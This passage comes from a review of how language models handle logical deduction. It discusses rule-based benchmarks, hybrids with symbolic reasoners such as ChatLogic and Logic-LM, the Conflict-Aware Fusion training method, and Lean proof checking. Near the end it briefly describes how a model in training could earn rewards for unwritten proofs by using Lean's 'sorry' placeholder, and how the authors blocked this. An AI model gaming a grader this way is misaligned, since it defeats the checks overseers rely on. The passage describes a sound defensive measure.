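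GPT-4, the best model overall, scored 51.4% on the list tasks but only 11.9% on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the researchers had converted into tables of numbers. They concluded that language models could not yet reason soundly in the abstract.

Two of the datasets also show how much the format matters. ACRE asks which objects switch on a light. GPT-4 scored 51.2% when it got lists of numbers, but 27.2%, below the 33% expected from guessing, when it got descriptions in words. On RAVEN, a set of shape puzzles with eight options, it did better with words (69.7%) than with symbols (53.5%). A low score on one version may reflect the encoding as much as the model's ability to find rules. Yun (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, replicated the poor results of studies like this one, but argued from additional experiments that they do not justify such a strong conclusion.

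All these scores are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predate models trained to reason at length before they answer.

### "Anne is green or blue"

In December 2025 Bao, Fu and Witbrock returned to artificial rule problems with a benchmark that they revised in 2026. In its basic example, Anne is green or blue, and there are six rules:

1. Green people are cold.
2. Blue people are cold.
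3. Cold people are rough.
4. Rough people are young.
5. Young people are cold.
6. Young people are nice.

The four questions are whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice. She is cold whichever colour she is, and the other three conclusions follow in turn. The researchers then change the problem in several ways.

| Change | Example | Cold | Rough | Young | Nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | true | true | true | true |
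| Delete a redundant rule | remove rule 5 | true | true | true | true |
| Delete an essential rule | remove rule 6 | true | true | true | false |
| Add a contradiction | add "Anne is not cold or not nice" | false | false | false | false |
| Rewrite by a law of logic | rule 3 becomes "people who are not rough are not cold" | true | true | true | true |

An early version of the paper combined a rewrite with the deletion of rule 6 in one example and presented the changed answer as a sign that equivalent rules can lead to different conclusions. The revision corrects this by attributing the changed answer to the deletion alone.

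The researchers tested BERT and two small generative models, Qwen2 and TinyLlama. They used six logical laws, including contraposition and double negation, first one at a time, then two to five together.

| Test | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redundant rule deleted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Essential rule deleted | 29.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
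| Contradiction added | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One law, lowest score | 99.25% | 95.25% | 100% |
| Two to five laws | 100% | 64.5% | 99.25% |

Single rewrites barely affected accuracy. Several at once affected only Qwen2, whose accuracy fell by 35.5 points. Models did far worse after an essential deletion or when the premises contradicted each other. Bao, Fu and Witbrock attribute the collapse under contradiction to "logic inertia", meaning that a model continues along a learned line of deduction even though the premises have become inconsistent.

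### Is it inertia?

The 0% score under contradiction depends on the benchmark's convention for which answers count as correct. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a model that answers "true" to all four questions has made no error, and neither has one that answers "false". An ordinary forward-chaining program with no check for contradictions would answer "true" to all four once it had handled the two possible colours. Under the benchmark's convention, a reasoner should stop when it detects a contradiction, and the correct answer to every question from then on is "false". The researchers acknowledge other options, such as giving some rules priority over others.

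The problems do not state this convention. They consist of facts, rules and true-or-false questions, with no way to answer that the premises conflict. The small models had also not yet been through the team's training, which teaches them to stop at a contradiction and largely removes the failure. Their 0% score shows that they did not follow a policy nobody had taught them, which is a much weaker finding than an inability to notice contradictions.

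Another, simpler explanation for much of the table is that the models may always answer "true". In the original example the answer to every question is "true", and it stays "true" after a redundant deletion or an equivalent rewrite. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, a model that always answers "true" would score 100% on those tests and 0% under contradiction. It could also score exactly 25% after an essential deletion. For instance, if rule 3 is removed, only "Anne is cold" still follows, so "true" would be right for one question in four.

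Always giving the same answer cannot explain all the results, because it would have kept Qwen2 at 100% on the stacked rewrites. But RuleTaker's results suggest that the balance of true and false answers matters, because RoBERTa, after training on equal numbers of true and false statements, usually changed its answer when a sentence it needed was missing. Adding false statements to the unaltered problems in the new benchmark would show whether the models use the rules at all on those problems.

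An inconsistency in the paper also makes the contradiction scores harder to trust. The paper twice reports what appears to be the same run of Qwen2, trained on a mixture of altered problems. In both reports, the model scores 52.5% on the original problems and 40.5% after an essential deletion, but its score under contradiction is 0% in one and 97.2% in the other.

GPT-4o did better, resolving 56.0% of contradiction cases, but this figure may not be comparable with the small models' 0%, which counts a problem as correct only if all its answers are correct. A model guessing at random on problems with four questions would get about half the questions right, but all four right in only about one problem in 16. If the 56.0% counts questions individually, it is barely better than guessing.

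### Newer models on rule-based deduction

Accuracy on simple deduction has risen quickly in independent tests. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, used PrOntoQA, a program that generates deduction problems of one to three steps. They chose statements that are false in the real world and added irrelevant ones, so a model could not rely on general knowledge. Guessing would score 50%.

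Without special instructions, GPT-3.5 scored 47%, GPT-4 83% and GPT-4o 93%. GPT-4 usually wrote only "True" or "False", whereas GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, so part of GPT-4o's improvement probably came from writing out the steps. When the researchers explained forward chaining in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus rose from 83% to 97% and Llama 3.1 405B from 73% to 98%. McGinness and Baumgartner concluded that progress had stalled between December 2023 and August 2024, but scores were already so close to 100% that the test could show little further progress.

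Later results on syllogisms show progress. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, as in "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) gave GPT-5 all 256 classical forms, 24 of which are valid. They wrote each form in four ways, from ordinary words to long strings of random letters, which changes the wording but not the logic. GPT-5 decided correctly in 98.0% to 100% of cases.

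Dong and colleagues also checked the models' explanations. GPT-5 gave both a correct decision and a correct explanation in 90.2% to 93.4% of cases. In an earlier evaluation using the same method, GPT-3.5 reached at most 46.9% and GPT-4o at most 82.4%. The smaller GPT-5-nano had a much bigger gap between decisions and explanations than GPT-5. With ordinary words, it decided 97.7% of cases correctly, but got both the decision and the explanation right in only 62.5%.

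Despite these gains, Dong and colleagues argue that a model trained on data can never match a symbolic reasoner, partly because training stops once accuracy reaches 100%, which leaves the faulty explanations uncorrected. That would be true only if training rewarded nothing but the final answer, and developers can reward correct explanations too. Dong and colleagues also point out that a model cannot give a probability of 100% to both "all A are C" and "some A are C", although both follow in the example above. But a model that gave each 50% would still never state an invalid conclusion.

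Frontier models now quickly reach near-perfect scores on many logic benchmarks made from templates, but their answers are less stable when researchers alter harder problems. Liu and colleagues found that o3 and two other recent models changed many of their answers when the rules were rewritten. They also found that models generalised poorly to unfamiliar logical forms.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) tested how models handle changes to logical operators. It edited a formal version of each problem without changing the right answer, then translated the result back into English. Models sometimes adapted correctly but often lost track of what the change implied, regardless of their size or family. Some of these failures could come from the translation, since automatic rewriting can produce awkward or ambiguous sentences, as it did with AMR-LDA.

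*LogiConBench* (2026) tests how models handle contradictions more directly than marking every answer "false" does. It generates combinations of rules at a chosen depth and labels them for logical consistency, so the answer key does not depend on what a reasoner should do after finding a conflict. The benchmark was still difficult for the leading models of the time.

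## Joining a language model to a symbolic reasoner

A symbolic reasoner is a program that derives conclusions from formal statements by fixed rules. It applies the rules exactly, however many steps are needed, but it cannot read English, so a hybrid system pairs it with a language model. Researchers connected with the Strong AI Lab have tried two such designs. In ChatLogic, the language model translates the problem into formal statements and the reasoner answers it. Conflict-Aware Fusion has the language model answer the problem itself and uses the reasoner only during training, to grade the answers.

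### How ChatLogic works

*ChatLogic* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses pyDatalog, a Python library for logic programming, as the reasoner. Witbrock is not an author, but Bao is a co-author and the code is in the lab's public repository.

One of their examples comes from PARARULE-Plus, the lab's dataset of deeper rule problems. Anne is huge and strong. People who are not big are rough, people who are rough and not big are dull, and dull people are small. The question is whether Anne is tiny. ChatLogic handles it in five steps:

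1. A script fills in missing facts. No rule has "big" as its conclusion, so only a stated fact could make Anne big. There is no such fact, so under the closed-world assumption she is not big. Language models often missed this, so the script finds attributes of this kind and adds sentences such as "Anne is not big".
2. The language model translates the problem into pyDatalog, with a hand-written example as a guide. "Anne is huge" becomes `+huge('Anne')`, and the first rule becomes `rough(X) <= ~big(X)`, where ~ means "not".
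3. The model translates the program back into English and compares the result with the original. If it finds a difference in meaning, it goes back to step 2.
4. If the program fails to run, the model reads the error message and rewrites the code. A limit on this loop is necessary because the model can get stuck making useless repairs.
5. The program runs and prints 1 for "true" or 0 for "false".

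The program can derive that Anne is rough, dull and small. None of the rules printed in the paper leads to "tiny", so the correct answer is "false". ChatGPT alone also answered "false", but its reasoning was bad because it assumed that huge people are big and concluded that Anne is not rough. In this example, ChatLogic therefore improved the reasoning but not the answer.

The same confusion could get past ChatLogic's checks. Suppose the model translated "Anne is huge" as `+big('Anne')`. The back-translation would read "Anne is big", and a model that treats the two words as synonyms would not detect the difference. The program would also run without an error message.

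### Where ChatLogic helps

Wang and colleagues tested three models on 400 PARARULE-Plus problems, 100 at each depth from 2 to 5.

| Model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | ChatLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 38.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.8% | 10.5% | 18.3% |

GPT-3.5's 14-point gain over chain of thought is too large to be chance, but GPT-4's 4-point gain could be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. There is also no sign that the reasoner helped GPT-4 more on longer chains. ChatLogic was 8 points ahead of chain of thought at depths 3 and 4, but the two methods tied at depths 2 and 5.

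On the CONCEPTRULES problems, GPT-4 with chain of thought matched ChatLogic or beat it by one point on all four versions, with scores of 94% to 97%. ChatLogic did help the weaker models, raising GPT-3.5's scores by 6 to 16 points over chain of thought and Llama 2's by 4 to 8, although each version had only 100 test problems.

Many of the PARARULE-Plus scores are below 50%, which is what guessing would give if true and false answers were equally common. Llama 2's score of 4.8% is so low that faulty deduction alone is unlikely to explain it. The model may often have given no usable answer, or said that the question could not be settled when the closed-world assumption required "false".

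ChatLogic helps with both problems, since its programs print only 1 or 0 and its script adds the closed-world facts. Wang and colleagues describe the script as part of ChatLogic, so the other two methods may not have had these facts. In that case, some of the gain comes from the script rather than the reasoner. The GPT-4 results fit this explanation, because ChatLogic's advantage disappeared on CONCEPTRULES, where it did not use the script. But GPT-4 also had little room to improve there. Giving the completed facts to all three methods would separate the script's effect from the reasoner's.

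Most of ChatLogic's remaining errors probably come from translation. On a separate sample of 100 PARARULE-Plus problems, the team counted how many programs ran without an error message and produced the right output. For GPT-4, the share was 54% at first, 64% with the back-translation check and 70% with error repair as well. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 26% to 50% and then 62%. GPT-4's final figure is close to ChatLogic's 73% accuracy, as expected if pyDatalog makes no mistakes and wrong answers usually come from faulty programs.

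This count does not separate programs that crashed from programs that ran but misrepresented the problem. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on a hybrid that chooses a formal language for each problem, reports both how many translations the solver could execute and how many of those gave the right answer.

### Other hybrids and the translation problem

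ChatLogic's closest precursor is Logic-LM, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. In Logic-LM, a language model translates the problem, an external solver draws the conclusion, and the model uses the solver's error messages to repair its translation, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. LINC, also from 2023, makes several translations and takes a majority vote on the answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Voting helps with occasional mistakes, but not with those the model makes every time.

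*Leibniz* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Logic-LM with chain-of-thought prompting on two datasets. ProofWriter contains rule-based problems whose answers are "true", "false" or "unknown", and FOLIO has more varied language and harder logic.

| Model | ProofWriter, chain of thought | ProofWriter, Logic-LM | FOLIO, chain of thought | FOLIO, Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2% | 58.3% | 57.4% | 62.7% |
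| GPT-4 | 68.1% | 79.7% | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 66.5% | 72.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.7% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 61.8% |

The solver helped the two older models and hurt the two newer ones. One possible reason is that newer models reason better in words, so translation errors now cause more mistakes than the solver prevents. Another is that Logic-LM's prompts date from 2023 and may not suit newer models. The team also had little reason to tune Logic-LM, since it was a competitor to their own system, Leibniz.

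The opening figure of the *Leibniz* paper contains an example of a translation error, apparently by accident. The rule "All blue, quiet people are white" becomes "blue or quiet people are white" in symbols. The system then concludes that Anne is white, although the only facts given about her are that she is quiet and smart. A solver would draw the same conclusion from the mistranslated rule.

Leibniz does not use an external solver. One copy of the language model works forward from the facts in both words and symbols, while another works backward from the question. With Qwen2.5-72B, Leibniz scored 86.3% on ProofWriter, 14 points more than chain of thought, but its accuracy fell from 97.3% at depth 0 to 68.4% at depth 5. A solver given a correct translation would not lose accuracy with depth, at least on problems small enough to search fully.

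Other researchers have tried to improve the translation itself. CLOVER breaks sentences into their smallest statements and records how they depend on each other, according to *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025). *NL2LOGIC* (2026) writes each formula using a syntax tree as a guide. It reports almost no syntax errors and a 31% improvement on reasoning tasks over Logic-LM's own translation step.

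Even small models can translate problems reliably when the language is simple enough. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, used models of 10 to 14 billion parameters to put PrOntoQA problems into a standard form for Z3, a widely used solver. These hybrids scored 98% to 100%. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before answering, scored 92% to 97% and needed about five times as much computation.

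McGinness and Baumgartner also used Z3 to catch translation errors. They tested whether the premises were consistent with the statement in question, and then whether they were consistent with its negation. Every problem has a definite answer, so exactly one of the two should be consistent with the premises. If Z3 gave the same result both times, the model had to correct its translation. This check misses an error that turns a true statement into a false one, but the three models scored at least 99.3% without it, so there were few errors to catch.

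The solver's main benefit on these problems was lower cost. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 100% without a solver when the prompt explained forward chaining. The problems need at most three steps, so these scores are weak evidence about whether a solver would still help such models on long chains.

### Conflict-Aware Fusion: the reasoner as a grader

A hybrid like ChatLogic has to translate every new problem into a formal version. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) avoids this by using the reasoner only in training, where a program generates the problems, so their formal versions are already available. The trained model then answers without the reasoner. The method aims to fix the failures the team found with its benchmark of altered rule problems, especially on problems that contain a contradiction, where the benchmark counts "false" as the correct answer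 to every question.

Training has four stages:

1. The model learns from 11,200 problems with written-out solutions, all of which begin with a step that checks the facts.
2. The model learns to prefer one of two solutions to a contradictory problem. The better solution detects the contradiction and stops, while the worse one declares the premises consistent and carries on. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
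3. The model learns to treat logically equivalent problems alike, through a penalty that the researchers call LIRE (logical invariance regularisation).
4. The model writes its own solutions, and a forward-chaining program rewards or penalises the final answer.

LIRE compares the model's predictions for an original problem with its predictions for an equivalent version, such as one that has a contrapositive in place of a rule. The penalty is:

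L_inv = (1/2T) Σₜ [KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) + KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible next tokens after reading the original problem and the first t − 1 tokens of the correct solution, qₜ is the corresponding set for the rewritten problem, and T is the number of tokens in the solution. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Training adds this penalty to the usual loss for failing to predict the correct solution.

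In the last stage, the reward r is +1 if the model's final answer agrees with forward chaining and −1 if it does not, or if the answer is unreadable. The model then minimises:

L = −(r − b) log π(τ)

where π(τ) is the probability that the model gave to its solution τ, and b is a running average of recent rewards. A solution that earns more than the average becomes more likely, and one that earns less becomes less likely. Half of the problems in each batch are originals. The rest have a missing essential rule, a contradiction or an equivalent rewrite. An equivalent rewrite leaves the correct answer alone and the other two changes can alter it, so a single reward can teach the model when to change its answer and when to keep it.

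### The trade-off between the stages

The results show how LIRE and the reward pull in different directions. The last column covers problems with two to five rewrites at once.

| Model and stage | Original | Essential rule deleted | Contradiction | Several rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, stages 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, with LIRE | 81.2% | 59.0% | 34.4% | 99.3% |
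| Qwen2-1.5B, with the reward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, stage 1 only | 33.3% | 46.0% | 65.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, with LIRE | 54.9% | 50.3% | 34.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the reward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LIRE made the smaller model almost perfect on rewritten problems but cut its accuracy under contradiction from 100% to 34.4%. Bao and colleagues explain that the penalty suppresses any change in the model's output, even when the answer should change. A model can bring the penalty to zero by ignoring the rules, because its predictions would then be the same for both versions.

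The reward restored the lost accuracy, but the smaller model's score on rewritten problems fell from 99.3% to 77.3%. Compared with stages 1 and 2 alone, the full four stages improved only that score, by 13.8 points. The larger model reached 100% on every test. For both models, the reward came after LIRE, so the results do not show whether the reward would have worked without it.

The perfect scores also come from a narrow test. All the problems follow one template, with 80 groups used for training and 20 for testing. The contradictions come from a template too, and if they usually look like "Anne is not cold or not nice", a model could learn to answer "false" whenever it sees such a sentence. Training would not penalize this, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Adding similar sentences that do not contradict anything would show whether the model checks for consistency.

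Bao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to checking the premises first, not to training on altered problems alone. Their evidence includes Mixed-Aug, a version of Qwen2 trained on altered problems without the checking step. But this is the model with the two conflicting scores under contradiction. If 97.2% is correct, training on altered problems alone nearly solved the contradiction problem, although the model did much worse on the original problems. The case for the checking step is much stronger if the correct score is 0%.

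The researchers also tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on text from outside the benchmark. After training with all four stages, it recognised 98.2% of contradictions from LogicNLI, a set of logic problems, and 89.4% of those from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from everyday and literary English. After ordinary fine-tuning, it recognised 58.5% and 34.1%. Because the test contained only contradictions, it could not measure false alarms, and a model that called everything a contradiction would have scored 100%.

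### Checking the answers with Lean

The forward-chaining program can handle only simple rules. Bao and colleagues therefore tested whether Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, could replace it as the grader. A program translated 187 questions from the benchmark into Lean and tried to prove the expected answers.

Lean accepted proofs for 104 of the 105 true statements (99.0%), but for only 30 of the 82 false ones (36.6%). The difference comes mainly from the closed-world assumption. When the rule "young people are nice" is missing, the benchmark counts "Anne is nice" as false, but Lean requires a proof that she is not nice, and there is none. Among problems with an essential rule deleted, Lean accepted none of the 20 false answers.

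In the Lean sample, 32 of the 61 questions from unaltered problems have the answer "false", so a model that always answered "true" could not have scored 100% on problems like these. This also weakens one explanation of the benchmark's baseline results, that the small models answered "true" every time.

Bao and colleagues propose using Lean for true statements and forward chaining for false ones. So far, they have used Lean only to check answers, and they leave training with its verdicts as rewards to future work. In a pilot with eight hand-written solutions, they found that Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof without reporting failure, so they made their program count any use of "sorry" as an error. Otherwise, a model in training could earn rewards for proofs it had not written.

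By late 2026, language models were working with proof checkers on a far larger scale. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of agents running an Anthropic model wrote in 11 days. They followed a known human proof and produced 13 million lines of Lean code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was leading a separate effort to formalise the theorem, wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he had compiled the code and that it checks out. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents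 reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, starting from a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. As in ChatLogic, the model writes formal statements and a program applies the logic. But the risk of mistranslation is much smaller, because a separate program compared the final theorem with the version in Lean's standard mathematical library. ChatLogic has no reference version for a new problem, so it relies on the model to judge whether the translation is right.
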